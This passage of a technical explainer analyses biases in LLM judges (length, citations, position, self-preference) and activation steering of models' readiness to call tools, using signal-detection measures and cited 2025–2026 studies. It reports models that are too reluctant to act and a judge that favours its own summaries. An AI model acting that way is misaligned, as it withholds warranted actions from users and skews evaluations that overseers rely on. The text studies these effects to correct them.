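Accuracy can stay the same despite the improvement. If the developer removes exactly the bonus but leaves the threshold at 1.75, the judge accepts 40% of the good answers and 4% of the bad ones in both groups. Its accuracy is 68%, the same as before the fix. Accuracy rises to 77% only after the developer lowers the threshold to 0.75.

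The size of the bonus, and even its sign, varies between judges. *Judging the Judges* (2026) measured the preference for longer answers in five models. It ranged from +0.24 to +0.44 in three of them, was close to zero in GPT-4o, and was −0.12 in Claude, which preferred concise answers. Some reward models also prefer concise answers. A fixed length penalty that suited the first three models would worsen Claude's bias toward concise answers.

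### Testing with the cue on both sides

The authority-bias test in *The Judge Can Debias Itself* (2026), like most of Zhou and colleagues' benchmark, puts the cue only on the bad answer, so it can't detect overcorrection. On such a test (third column of the table above), the original judge scores 0.36, the properly corrected judge 0.86 and the overcorrected judge 0.99, so the overcorrection looks like the best fix.

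A two-sided test includes pairs where only the bad answer has the cue and pairs where only the good answer has it, and reports accuracy separately for each. If the judge is equally accurate on both, it has no net preference for or against the cue. If it is more accurate when the bad answer has the cue, the fix has overcorrected.

The formulas for d′ and c apply to such a test if picking the cited answer counts as the positive verdict. The original judge picks the cited answer in 99% of the pairs where that answer is better and 64% of those where it is worse, so d′ is about 2.1 and c is −1.4. After the exact correction, the rates are 86% and 14%, and c is 0. After the overcorrection, they are 36% and 1%, and c is +1.4. d′ is the same in all three cases, as expected of a fix that only removes a preference.

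Pairs of equal quality are also useful, because the tester doesn't need to know which answer is better. The judge in the example picks the cited answer in 92% of such pairs with the original bonus and in 8% after the overcorrection.

In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026) ran both kinds of test with real judges, which could also declare a tie. When the answers had the same content, GPT-5.5 picked the one with citations 85.8% of the time on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts. The rate was 50.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 47.2% for DeepSeek V4-Flash. In another 150 pairs, one answer was correct and the other wrong, and the citations were sometimes on the correct answer and sometimes on the wrong one. Accuracy on these pairs stayed at 93% or higher as the prompts told the judges more and more firmly to disregard citations.

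This rules out a drastic overcorrection but perhaps not a moderate one, because the errors were obvious. If the quality gap in the cue-bonus model were 5 instead of 1.5, even a judge with a fully reversed bonus would choose correctly in 98% of the pairs where the good answer has the citation. A two-sided test is more sensitive when the quality gap is small.

Zhao and colleagues did test smaller differences, and found another side effect. In 100 pairs, both answers reached the right conclusion, but the one with citations left out a step of the supporting argument. Two annotators agreed that the plain answer was better in 91 of the pairs. The stricter prompts stopped the judges from rewarding the citations, but also made them require a bigger difference before choosing either answer, so they called many of these pairs a tie. Because the citations were always on the worse answer, these pairs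 couldn't have exposed a bias against citations.

### When good answers have the cue more often

In the example, citations are equally common among good and bad answers. If 80% of the good answers and 20% of the bad ones had a citation, the same judge would have a pooled AUC of 0.92, and removing the bonus would lower it to 0.86. A citation would then be evidence of quality, and the ideal bonus would be about 1.85, close to the judge's bonus of 2. Length is often evidence of quality too, since a thorough answer tends to be longer than a careless one.

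Kallus and Zhou found a similar trade-off in criminal justice. They trained a model on data about US defendants to rank those who did not reoffend above those who committed a violent offence. The AUC was 0.74 among Black defendants and 0.70 among white ones. But when a defendant who did not reoffend was compared with one of the other race who did, the model ranked the non-reoffender higher only 60% of the time if that person was Black, against 81% if that person was white. Rescaling one group's scores made these two figures almost equal, at about 72%. A rescaling that keeps the order within a group can't change the AUC within it. The pooled AUC fell from 0.743 to 0.730, probably because race and reoffending were correlated in the data.

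A judge's verdicts alone can't show whether its preference for long answers is a bias. Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) prove this for a pairwise version of the cue-bonus model in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*. If the quality of every elaborate answer were higher by some amount and the bonus for elaboration lower by the same amount, the model would predict the same verdicts, so collecting more comparisons doesn't help. On 48 sets of real verdicts, every value of the bonus fitted the data equally well. The standard correction avoids this problem by assuming that quality and length are unrelated. Researchers can test for position bias without such an assumption, by showing the judge the same two answers in both orders.

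When Xu and colleagues built answers of known quality and elaborated some of them at random, the assumption held. For five cheap judges, the correction added 20 to 32 percentage points to the share of the truly best answers that the judge ranked in its top five. For Llama-3.1-8B, the share rose from 50% to 82%. But for a simulated judge with no bias, the correction lowered the share from 86% to 79%. The benefit shrank as quality and elaboration became more correlated, and the correction became harmful at a correlation somewhere between 0.22 and 0.60, depending on the set-up. This explains why the same correction helped on the LLMBar benchmark, which contains attractive but worse answers, and hurt on SummEval and Nectar.

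Xu and colleagues suggest showing the judge the same content with and without the elaboration to measure the bonus. They also suggest testing the correction on ten or more answers with trusted labels, and not using it if it doesn't help.

With more human labels, researchers can estimate the bonus directly. In *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments*, Maia Polo, Wang and colleagues (2025) model a judge's score as a multiple of the score a person would give, plus a weighted sum of features such as length. They argue that a correction should bring the judge closer to human preferences rather than remove a feature's influence. If people value the feature too, removing its influence would widen the gap between the judge and people.

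### Correcting confidence group by group

CaLLM, a method from October 2026, takes this approach for many biases at once. *A CallM Judge Is a Better Judge* (2026) describes how it corrects a judge's stated confidence after each verdict, with the help of human labels. For each pair of answers, the judge states the probability f that a person would prefer the first one. Y is 1 if the person does prefer it and 0 if not. The bias within a group of comparisons, such as those where the first answer is longer, is then

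bias = the largest value of |average of (Y − f)| over all confidence bands

A band is a range of confidence, such as 80% to 90%. If the judge's average confidence in that band is 85%, but people prefer the first answer in only 65% of those comparisons, the bias in the group is at least 20 percentage points. Without the bands, overconfidence in one range could cancel out underconfidence in another. An overcorrected judge also counts as biased, because the definition ignores the sign of the gap.

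Bias in this sense differs from the bonus b, because a judge that is indifferent to length but overconfident about everything would be biased in every group. Much of the initial error in the experiments seems to have come from this kind of general overconfidence. The main judge was Muse-Glimmer-30B, an open-weight model from Meta. On ArenaExpl, a collection of votes by chatbot users, its error was about 16% for position, for length and for model family (whether an answer came from the judge's own family of models).

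A model is multicalibrated if its confidence matches the outcomes in many overlapping groups at once. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) introduced the idea as a protection against unfair discrimination. To achieve it, CaLLM uses MCGrad, a procedure that Tax, Haimovich and colleagues (2025) developed at Meta. CaLLM first turns both answers into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent a text's content and style. It subtracts one embedding from the other and compresses the difference to between 4 and 32 numbers. MCGrad then fits small decision trees to the human labels, using these numbers and the judge's confidence as inputs.

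The trees search for regions where confidence and human choices disagree, without anyone having to specify which answers are long. For example, when the first answer is much longer and the judge is very confident, people might prefer that answer less often than the judge's confidence implies. MCGrad then lowers the confidence in that region. This moves comparisons into other confidence bands, where they can cause new errors, so MCGrad repeats the search with the corrected confidence as input. It stops when another round would no longer reduce the error on held-out labels.

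Whether CaLLM can remove a bias that nobody has named depends on what the embeddings contain. The paper proves that the remaining bias is at most the sum of two terms, plus a small allowance for imperfect calibration. The first term is the part of the judge's error that the embeddings can't predict, multiplied by the part of group membership that they can't predict, so it is zero if the embeddings fully predict either one. The second is the trees' error in approximating the group, multiplied by the systematic error that can still be predicted from the embeddings.

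Suppose that a judge gives the first answer a 50% chance of being preferred in every pair, and that all pairs have the same embedding. People prefer the first answer 70% of the time in half of the pairs and 30% of the time in the other half. The judge is perfectly calibrated overall but off by 20 points in each half, and the trees cannot separate the halves.

Both terms disappear if the researchers name the bias by adding the group as an input, for example a number showing which answer is longer. Only the allowance for imperfect calibration remains, divided by the share of comparisons in that group and band, so the guarantee is weak for rare groups. In the experiments, naming the biases cut the length error from 5.6% to 2.8% on PKU, a set of safety-related prompts, and from 7.5% to 4.0% on PPE, another set of user votes.

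The feature doesn't always have to be named. On PKU, trees of the kind MCGrad uses could not predict an answer's position from the embeddings. CaLLM still reduced the position error from 12.3% to 2.8%, and naming the position lowered it only slightly more, to 2.6%.

### When the correction raises accuracy

A correction changes accuracy only where it moves the confidence across 50% and so reverses the verdict. Suppose that the corrected confidence in a reversed verdict is 60%, and that this figure is right. The new verdict is then correct 60% of the time and the old one would have been correct 40% of the time, a gain of 20 points. With f* for the corrected confidence, the general condition is

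gain in accuracy ≥ share of verdicts reversed × average of |2f* − 1| among them − allowance for imperfect calibration

Correcting the bias raises accuracy if confidence in the reversed verdicts is high enough to outweigh the remaining calibration error. That confidence must be calibrated among the pairs where the judge originally chose the first answer, and separately among those where it chose the second. If the correction reverses 10% of the verdicts at 60% confidence, accuracy rises by 2 points, minus an allowance for calibration error. However, 40 of every 100 reversals replace a correct verdict with a wrong one.

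The researchers tested CaLLM on five benchmarks, with separate prompts for fitting and testing. The table also shows Platt scaling, a standard method that adjusts all confidences with a single S-shaped curve. The length error adds up the gaps between outcomes and confidence, in order of confidence, for the worst length group.

| Benchmark | Comparisons | Accuracy: raw | Platt | CaLLM | Length error: raw | Platt | CaLLM |
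|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PKU | 73,900 | 63% | 64% | 69% | 22.5% | 18.6% | 5.6% |
| ArenaExpl | 53,800 | 63% | 65% | 68% | 16.2% | 9.5% | 4.5% |
| PPE | 10,200 | 64% | 65% | 67% | 16.1% | 11.7% | 7.5% |
| RewardBench | 3,000 | 86% | 88% | 93% | 13.1% | 10.3% | 5.2% |
| MT-Bench | 709 | 79% | 80% | 81% | 16.2% | 18.5% | 13.5% |

With CaLLM, accuracy rose by 4.6 points on average. The median reduction in error was about 64% for position, 60% for length and 46% for model family. CaLLM had lower error than all five alternatives, which included the raw judge and methods that target a single bias, in 11 of 14 combinations of benchmark and bias. The three exceptions were on the two smallest benchmarks, where it had the fewest labels to learn from.

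### Aligned thresholds or new information

These gains could come from aligning the judge's thresholds for different kinds of answers. The embeddings could also contain information about which answer is better that the judge didn't use, in which case the trees would be acting as a second judge. The size of the gain doesn't distinguish between these explanations, since aligning thresholds alone raised accuracy by 9 points in the cue-bonus example. Within-cue AUC would be more informative, but the paper reports accuracy and log loss (a measure of the quality of the probabilities), not AUC.

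Platt scaling can't reorder comparisons, so its results show how much a single adjustment achieves. It raised accuracy by 1.4 points on average, less than a third of CaLLM's gain, but accounted for about two thirds of the improvement in log loss. Correcting general overconfidence therefore explains most of the improvement in the probabilities, but not most of the gain in accuracy.

Two other methods grouped similar comparisons into clusters and corrected each cluster separately. Their accuracy was within a percentage point of Platt scaling's on every benchmark. On PKU, one of them removed position bias about as well as CaLLM, with an error of 2.9%, but its accuracy was only 64%, compared with CaLLM's 69%. Fixing position bias can't explain that difference, but fixing length bias might, because the cluster method left a length error of 17.7%.

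The results on RewardBench are the best evidence that CaLLM adds new information. A method that corrects only for length reduced the length error there to 7.6%, close to CaLLM's 5.2%. Asking the judge in both orders and averaging the results gave a slightly lower position error than CaLLM. Yet no method that targets a single bias exceeded 88% accuracy, while CaLLM reached 93%. CaLLM corrects all the biases together, which may account for part of the gap. But some of RewardBench's pairs reward refusing a dangerous request, and embeddings may make refusals easy to recognise. Trees could use this to learn which answer tends to win without correcting any bias.

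The information can come from a model other than the judge. The main experiments used embeddings from the judge's activations. With embeddings from a separate model of 0.6 billion parameters, accuracy was still 69% on PKU and 91% on RewardBench, but on ArenaExpl it fell from 68% to 66%, one point above Platt scaling.

Results from Meta show that MCGrad often changes the order of scores. Tax and colleagues report that it improved the area under the precision-recall curve, which depends only on that order, for 76.7% of more than 120 models. But this is a pooled measure, so aligning thresholds could also raise it.

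Human labels can also introduce a preference for a cue. If people choose the longer answer 65% of the time when the judge is undecided, CaLLM will learn to favour longer answers. This correction is right if the goal is to predict human choices. But if people choose longer answers because they look more thorough, CaLLM gives the judge a bias it didn't have before.

Two further runs would help to separate the explanations. One would give the trees only the judge's confidence and the named cues, so they could do little more than align thresholds. The other would give them only the embeddings, which would show how well they do alone as a second judge. If this second run scored close to 93% on RewardBench, little of the gain there would come from debiasing.

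## Steering a model's readiness to say yes

Activation steering adds the same vector to a model's activations whatever the model is reading. If the model then answers yes or no, the vector might make yes more likely by the same amount on every question, which would move the criterion without changing sensitivity. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) test this most directly in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*. They studied decisions to act, such as whether to use a tool, rather than judgments of answer quality, so their results are only indirect evidence about judges. Acting is the positive verdict here, so a positive c means the model is reluctant to act.

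Part of the work uses *When2Call* (Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara, 2025), a benchmark of requests where a model must decide whether to call a tool, ask for a missing detail or say that its tools can't help. Two small models, gemma-2-9b and Phi-3.5-mini, have almost the same balanced accuracy on it, 65% and 64%. But gemma-2-9b rarely calls a tool even when it should (c = +0.76), while Phi-3.5-mini calls one on most requests (c = −0.64). Making both models more likely to call a tool would therefore help gemma-2-9b but harm Phi-3.5-mini.

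### A test with computed evidence

When2Call only labels whether each request needs a tool. To measure how a model responds to stronger or weaker evidence, Dong and colleagues built FLIPACT, a set of 1,880 questions about everyday physical situations. Each question describes a state, such as a person's body being very hot, names a tool, and asks whether using it is wise.

A number v stands for the state. It is 0 when everything is normal, and for temperature it runs from −3 (dangerously cold) to +3 (dangerously hot). The tool changes the state by t, which is −2 for an ice bath and +1 for a blanket. The evidence for acting is how much closer to normal the tool brings the state:

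evidence = |v| − |v + t|

The right answer is yes if this is above 0.

| State | Tool | State afterwards | Evidence | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly cold (−1) | Blanket (+1) | 0 | +1 | Yes |
| Slightly cold (−1) | Ice bath (−2) | −3 | −2 | No |
| Very hot (+2) | Ice bath (−2) | 0 | +2 | Yes |
| Very hot (+2) | Blanket (+1) | +3 | −1 | No |
| Slightly hot (+1) | Ice bath (−2) | −1 | 0 | No |

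The same tool helps in one state and harms in another, so to succeed a model must use information about the situation as well as what a blanket is for. Language models estimated the direction and strength of each tool's effect, but the formula determined the answers.

The researchers then fitted an S-shaped curve to how often each model said yes:

log-odds of yes = a × (evidence − τ)

The slope a is the sensitivity, since a model that separates good actions from bad ones has a steep curve. The crossing point τ is the criterion, the level of evidence at which the model says yes half the time. A positive τ means the model is too reluctant to say yes.

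Across 44 open models, sensitivity mostly rose with size within a family, and it correlated at about 0.7 with d′ on three of four other benchmarks. The criterion depended more on the particular model. For example, two 24-billion-parameter releases of Mistral-Small had τ of +2.18 and −1.10. Without step-by-step reasoning, 18 of the 21 models whose criterion the researchers could estimate well were too reluctant. But the correlation between τ on FLIPACT and c on When2Call was −0.01, so a model's reluctance in one task does little to predict its reluctance in another.

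The size of τ also needs careful interpretation. Models responded to whether a tool would help, but hardly to how much. The median rate of yes answers was 13% to 17% for harmful actions and 43% to 52% for helpful ones, with no steady rise within either group. In 9 of the 21 models the rate never reached 50%, so their τ is a crossing point that exists only on the fitted curve. τ also behaves like c divided by d′, so it moves towards zero when sensitivity rises, even if c doesn't change.

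### Why a constant vector should only move the threshold

Suppose that steering takes place at the last step before the answer. A list of numbers h, the final activation, determines the logits, the raw scores from which the model computes the probabilities of its next token. With u_yes and u_no for the weights of the two answers, the margin in favour of yes is

m = (u_yes − u_no) · h

and the model prefers yes if m is above 0. Steering replaces h with h + λw, where w is the steering vector and λ its strength. The new margin is

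m′ = (u_yes − u_no) · (h + λw) = m + λ(u_yes − u_no) · w

The added term doesn't contain h, so it is the same number, k, for every question. If a warranted action had a margin of +1.2 and an unwarranted one −0.5, a k of 1 raises the margins to +2.2 and +0.5. The model now answers yes to both, but the gap is still 1.7. The steered model answers yes when m + k is above 0, which is the same as m being above −k, so it is the original model with a different threshold. Adding k to every margin keeps the questions in the same order, so the ROC curve and AUC don't change. In the FLIPACT formula, adding k to the log-odds leaves the slope at a and lowers τ by k/a. With a slope of 0.5, a k of 1 lowers τ by 2.

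Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues reach the same formula from probability theory in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025). They divide a model's log-odds into a prior belief and the evidence in the prompt, and argue that steering adds a constant to the prior. They asked Llama-3.1-8B whether it agreed with statements typical of, say, a psychopath, while varying the steering strength and the number of example answers in the prompt. Predictions made by adding the two effects had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's behaviour on held-out data. But they fitted averages over many questions, so their results can't show whether individual questions kept their order.

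Adding a constant offset can't remove a bias toward a cue from a judge that scores single answers, just as subtracting the same amount from every score can't. A steering vector can remove such a bias only if it affects some inputs more than others.

### Where the exact result breaks down

Real models do not read the answer directly from h. They first normalise it, which roughly means dividing it by its length. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, give the logits of a steered model as

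logits = W · norm(h + λw + R)

where W contains the weights of all tokens, h is now the activation at the layer where the researcher adds the vector, and R is everything that later layers do in response to it.

Normalisation alone can change the order of two questions. Suppose h has a length of 10 and a component of 2 in the direction of yes for one question, and a length of 5 and a component of 0.5 for another. Dividing by length gives margins of 0.20 and 0.10. Adding 3 in the direction of yes raises the components to 5 and 3.5 and the lengths to 11 and 6.08, so the margins become 0.45 and 0.58. The second question now ranks higher, although the added vector was the same for both.

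R has a similar effect, because later layers combine the vector with whatever the model is reading. Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025) measured this in models solving maths problems in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*. One layer after the injection, the change in the activations pointed in nearly the same direction for every token. In later layers, the directions diverged but remained related.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that, at extreme steering strengths, the logits approach values that depend only on the vector, not on the input. A model in that state gives every question the same margin between yes and no, so its AUC is 0.5. They also prove that, in a simplified and perfectly trained model, any small amount of steering worsens the prediction of the next token. The probabilities in that model become less accurate, but the margins keep their order, so discrimination does not suffer.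 The order is kept because the simplified model has no normalisation and no later layers, so steering adds the same constant to a given token's logit for every question.

A constant vector can even make a model better at its task. Sinii and colleagues trained vectors with rewards for correct maths answers, and at many layers a single vector recovered much of the gain from retraining the whole model. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a vector at the last layer recovered more than half of that gain. It worked mainly by making the model start its solution with the word "To", and putting that word in the prompt gave about three quarters of the vector's gain. So a constant vector that favours certain tokens can improve a long answer by changing how it begins. The derivation above therefore applies to a judge that gives its verdict in one token, but not to one that reasons first.

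### Steering five models on When2Call

To find a steering vector, Dong and colleagues recorded each model's activations at the last token of every FLIPACT question, 60% of the way through the layers. They trained a linear classifier to predict from these activations whether the model would say yes, and used the classifier's weights as the vector. The classifier was trained without the correct answers, so the vector represents what makes the model say yes, whether or not yes is correct.

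They added this vector while the models answered 600 When2Call requests, half of which needed a tool. The table shows the results at the selected strengths.

| Model | Calls before | Calls after | c before | c after | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 56% | 60% | −0.18 | −0.32 | −2.2 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 47% | 50% | +0.10 | +0.01 | +0.5 |
| gemma-2-9b | 24% | 29% | +0.78 | +0.59 | +0.2 |
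| Mistral-Small-24B | 37% | 55% | +0.39 | −0.13 | −3.2 |
| phi-4 | 57% | 59% | −0.30 | −0.33 | −3.8 |

Steering made all five models more ready to act. For Qwen3-8B, hits rose from 244 to 251 out of 300 and false alarms from 90 to 110. Steering corrected 10 of the model's decisions and caused 23 new errors, and the model's d′ fell from about 1.41 to 1.32.

The changes in d′ are small partly because of how the researchers chose the steering strengths. They considered only strengths that kept d′ within 25% of its original value, then picked the one that lowered c the most. So the table can't show that steering generally preserves sensitivity. On two other benchmarks, no strength kept Mistral-Small-24B's d′ within that range.

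Even at the selected strengths, steering seems to have reduced sensitivity somewhat. Mistral-Small-24B ended up closer to neutral than it started, so a threshold shift alone should have raised its accuracy if the evidence curves are equally wide, but its accuracy fell by 3.2 points. For phi-4, whose d′ on When2Call is 1.8, a shift in c from −0.30 to −0.33 should have lowered accuracy by about 0.2 points, but accuracy fell by 3.8.

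As a control, the researchers also steered with random vectors of the same length. For Qwen3-8B, gemma-2-9b and Mistral-Small-24B, the chosen vector moved c at least three times as far as the random ones, and most of the effect remained after they removed the parts of the vector associated with refusal, flattery and general engagement. For Qwen3.5-27B, the chosen vector moved c no further than random vectors did. For phi-4, the shift disappeared when the researchers chose the steering strength on half of the requests and measured the shift on the other half. Of the 16 models, 11 moved significantly towards acting, but only 4 passed every check.

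A random vector of the same length is a weak control, because most directions barely affect the answer. In a later test on four models, the chosen vector changed the margin between yes and no 8 to 40 times as much as a random one. The researchers therefore strengthened eight random vectors to try to match its average effect on the margin. Four left the criterion roughly where it was, and the other four made the model give the same answer to every question. None made a model readier to act while preserving its sensitivity, so the chosen direction has a special effect.

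### Distilling a steered model, and training on labels

The best evidence that sensitivity can stay the same comes from distillation, which trains an unsteered copy of a model to reproduce the steered version's next-token probabilities. Distillation changes the weights, so it is not inference-time debiasing, but it shows what the steered behaviour does once it is part of the model. Dong and colleagues distilled four models on half of the FLIPACT questions and, for contrast, trained the same models on the correct answers. The table gives the results on the other half of the questions.

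| Model | a: original | Distilled | Trained on answers | τ: original | Distilled | Trained on answers | Accuracy: original | Distilled | Trained on answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.47 | 0.55 | 1.09 | +2.33 | −2.11 | −0.02 | 60% | 64% | 78% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.75 | 0.73 | 1.22 | +1.88 | +0.86 | +0.18 | 65% | 70% | 83% |
| gemma-3-12b | 0.36 | 0.35 | 1.56 | +2.17 | +0.30 | −0.41 | 59% | 61% | 83% |
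| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.59 | 0.42 | 1.16 | +3.47 | +0.19 | +0.08 | 59% | 62% | 79% |

Distillation lowered the criterion (τ) in all four models, although the change for gemma-3-12b fell just short of significance. Sensitivity (a) did not change significantly in any model, but the data for Qwen3-8B and Mistral-Small-24B are too noisy to rule out a meaningful change. Qwen3-8B's criterion ended almost as far below zero, the neutral point, as it had started above it, because the researchers chose the strength that moved τ the furthest rather than the one that brought it closest to zero.

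The AUC results are stronger evidence. On five other benchmarks, the researchers ranked the questions by the log-probability of acting minus that of the best alternative. In all 20 combinations of model and benchmark, the change in AUC after distillation was statistically equivalent to zero within ±0.02. They chose the steering strengths on FLIPACT, so they did not select for this outcome. But they computed the AUC only for the distilled models, so these results don't resolve the doubts about the steered models on When2Call.

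On QuestBench, where the model judges whether a problem gives enough information to solve it, distillation lowered Qwen3-8B's c by 2.0 and raised its d′ by 0.72. Its AUC fell slightly, by 0.012. The evidence curves had unequal widths (a slope of 1.42), so the rise in d′ came from the shift in threshold.

Training on the correct answers raised sensitivity, and it raised accuracy by 17 to 24 points, compared with 1 to 5 for distillation. The same training lowered accuracy when the researchers shuffled the answers among similar questions, so the gain came from the labels rather than from practice with the format. The labels also moved the criterion. Qwen3-8B's τ fell to zero, whereas the rise in its slope from 0.47 to 1.09 would by itself only have roughly halved τ, to about +1.

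The improvement in discrimination did not carry over to other benchmarks. On those, d′ rose for some models and fell for others, and training on shuffled answers changed it by similar amounts. The models seem to have learned more about the tools in FLIPACT without becoming better in general at deciding when to act.

### A preference for the word "yes"

A model can become readier to say yes without becoming readier to act. The FLIPACT questions can't separate the two, because yes always means acting. The researchers therefore also asked reversed questions, such as whether using the tool would be a mistake. A model that is reluctant to act should say yes to these more often, while a model that prefers the word "no" should still say no.

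The measured criterion is τ_d + b with the original wording and τ_d − b with the reversed wording, where b is the preference for "no" and τ_d is the reluctance to act. For Qwen3.5-9B, b was +3.04 and τ_d was only +0.32, so nearly all of its apparent reluctance was a preference for "no". The same held for 3 of the other 15 models tested. Most of the rest were truly reluctant to act. Jev was too, and it has no answer word to prefer because it returns probabilities instead of text.

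The distilled models mostly acquired a preference for "yes". After distillation, Qwen3-8B chose to act 30 percentage points more often with the original wording and 11 points less often with the reversed wordings. A general readiness to act accounts for about 9 points and the preference for "yes" for about 20, assuming that readiness adds the same amount under both wordings, while the preference adds under the original wording and subtracts the same amount under the reversed ones. In gemma-3-12b, the whole shift came from the preference.

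Two of the benchmarks have no yes-or-no answers. When2Call labels its options with letters, and BFCL-miss-func lets the model write a tool call or a refusal freely. Distillation moved c towards acting on both, but by only 0.04 to 0.21, compared with up to 1.97 on the yes-or-no benchmarks. To test whether this small shift came from a preference for "yes", the researchers distilled two models from a version whose only change was a higher logit for that word. On these two benchmarks, this did not move c towards acting in gemma-3-12b, but it produced between half and three quarters of the shift in Qwen3-8B. Some readiness to act therefore carries over to other formats, but it is small.

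The same problem arises in research on whether models can detect changes to their own activations. In *Detecting the Disturbance*, Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2025) added vectors for concepts such as "dust" to Llama-3.1-8B and asked the model whether it had detected an injected thought. After adjustment for its usual preference for "no", the model seemed to be right up to 97% of the time. But the vectors also made it more likely to say that humans can breathe underwater without equipment. At the strongest setting, the margin for "yes" rose by 3.19 on the injected-thought question and by 3.22 on factual questions. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) likewise attributes the effect in a small model to a general shift towards "yes".

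In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), similar injections did not make the larger Claude Opus 4.1 say yes more often to unrelated questions. However, that experiment counted answers, which can miss a shift in the margin. In Llama, the average margin on the question about injected thoughts was −3.96 before the injection, so a rise of 3.19 would still have left it negative, favoring no.

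A judge's prompt creates the same ambiguity. If steering makes a judge prefer "yes", the judge becomes more lenient when asked whether an answer is acceptable and stricter when asked whether it contains an error. Testing both wordings would show how much of a change in the criterion c is a change in strictness rather than a preference for "yes".

### Choosing the direction and the strength

Whether making a model readier to say yes improves its accuracy depends on how ready it was before. Distillation raised balanced accuracy by up to 6 points wherever a model had been too reluctant to act. Where a model had already been too ready, accuracy usually fell by up to 4 points or stayed about the same. The exception was Mistral-Small-24B, which lost almost 10 points on When2Tool, a benchmark for judging whether a task needs a tool. It already acted in nearly every case where it should have, so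 making it readier could add little except false alarms.

The same reasoning explains a more favourable result by Shi, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*. They took six models that called tools too often on When2Call and steered them towards fewer calls. Overall accuracy improved, and the models still made nearly all the calls they should have made. A change in threshold can produce this result without any improvement in discrimination. For example, a model with a d′ of 1 and a c of −1.5 has a hit rate of 98% and a false-alarm rate of 84%. Raising c to −1 lowers the hit rate by 4 points and the false-alarm rate by 15.

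Dong and colleagues steered their five models towards acting and tested them on five benchmarks. Balanced accuracy fell in 12 of the 25 combinations and clearly improved in only 2. When they instead used 50 labelled examples from each benchmark to choose the direction and strength of steering, or no steering at all, 1 combination was worse and 5 were better. Much of the improvement over always steering towards acting came from leaving the model unsteered in about half of the combinations.

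They compared steering with a much simpler fix, adding a constant to the logit of one answer and choosing the constant from the same 50 examples. The constant is the offset k in the derivation, so it can't change the AUC. They could apply this fix in 20 combinations, and it improved 5 and made none worse. It did at least as well as steering in 19 of the 20. For phi-4 on When2Tool, for instance, it raised balanced accuracy by 10.7 points, compared with 8.4 for steering.

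For a judge that answers in one token, a developer can therefore get most of the benefit of this kind of steering by moving the threshold, which doesn't require access to the activations. Steering remains useful when there is no single answer token to adjust. It raised balanced accuracy by almost 5 points for two models on BFCL-miss-func, where models reply freely. Fixed token offsets are limited in such tasks. *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias* (2026) describes how applying one set of offsets at every step of a written answer changed its format and when the model stopped writing, but couldn't adapt the model's reasoning to the problem.

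## Steering a judge away from its own answers

A language model that compares its own answer with another model's often picks its own. This is a bias only when the other answer is better, so a good fix should reverse those votes and keep the ones where the judge's own answer deserved to win. In *Breaking the Mirror*, Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) steered a judge away from its own answers and counted how many votes of each kind changed.

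As in the earlier pairwise example, the positive verdict is the judge picking its own answer, so a negative c means the judge leans towards that answer.

### The experiment

The judge was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta. Llama and GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, each wrote one-sentence summaries of 1,000 news articles, and Llama then picked the better summary in each pair. One prompt hid which model wrote each summary, and another labelled Llama's own. The reference verdict was the majority vote of three other models (Phi-4, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet). Every model judged each pair in both orders, and the researchers dropped pairs where the order changed the verdict.

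Barzdukas and colleagues report that Llama gave its own summary an average probability of 0.52 when authorship was hidden, close to the reference judges' 0.48. With authorship labels, the average was 0.72. But Llama was also instructed to consider its own writing preferences in the prompt with labels, which may account for part of the rise.

Llama's vote and the reference verdict divide the pairs into four groups:

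| | Reference prefers Llama's summary | Reference prefers GPT-3.5's summary |
|---|---|---|
| Llama picks its own | Justified self-preference (hit) | Unjustified self-preference (false alarm) |
| Llama picks GPT-3.5's | Not reported (miss) | Correct vote for the other summary |

The researchers built steering vectors in two ways. Contrastive activation addition averages Llama's activations over unbiased votes and subtracts the average over biased ones:

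v = average activation (unbiased votes) − average activation (biased votes)

Adding v should make Llama's activations more like those that produce an unbiased vote. But every biased vote is for Llama's own summary, while many unbiased votes are for GPT-3.5's, so the vector may represent "pick the other summary" as much as "judge fairly".

The second method starts with an arbitrary vector and adjusts it step by step to make a wanted vote more likely and an unwanted one less likely:

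loss = −log P(wanted vote) − log(1 − P(unwanted vote))

The researchers trained this vector on the 20% of unjustified votes in which Llama was most confident. The target vote was always for GPT-3.5's summary, so a vector that made Llama reject its own summary every time would have had a near-perfect loss. The training did not reward keeping the justified votes.

They compared the vectors with a warning in the prompt and with direct preference optimization (DPO), a form of fine-tuning. They used DPO to train Llama to prefer the reference verdict to its opposite. Unlike the vectors and the warning, DPO changes Llama's weights.

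### Which votes changed

The table gives the share of votes that changed in each group. A perfect fix would score 100% in the first column and 0% in the other two.

| Method | Unjustified votes for itself | Justified votes for itself | Correct votes for GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning in the prompt | 0% | 100% | 88% |
| Fine-tuning (DPO) | 49% | 11% | 8% |
| Optimised vector, labels shown | 23% | 78% | 83% |
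| Contrastive vector, labels shown | 97% | 93% | 20% |
| Optimised vector, authorship hidden | 97% | 47% | 50% |
| Contrastive vector, authorship hidden | 97% | 87% | 23% |

Three of the four vectors overturned 97% of the unjustified votes, which is the paper's main result. But the contrastive vector with authorship hidden also overturned 87% of the justified ones, so it barely distinguished between the two kinds of vote.

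To turn these figures into d′ and c, we need Llama's hit and false-alarm rates before steering, which the paper doesn't report. As an illustration, suppose that H was 0.80 and FA was 0.50, so d′ was 0.84 and c was −0.42. We also need the flip rate in the unreported group, m, which is the share of misses that steering turned into hits. For the contrastive vector with authorship hidden, the rates after steering are

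FA = 0.50 × 0.03 + 0.50 × 0.23 = 0.13

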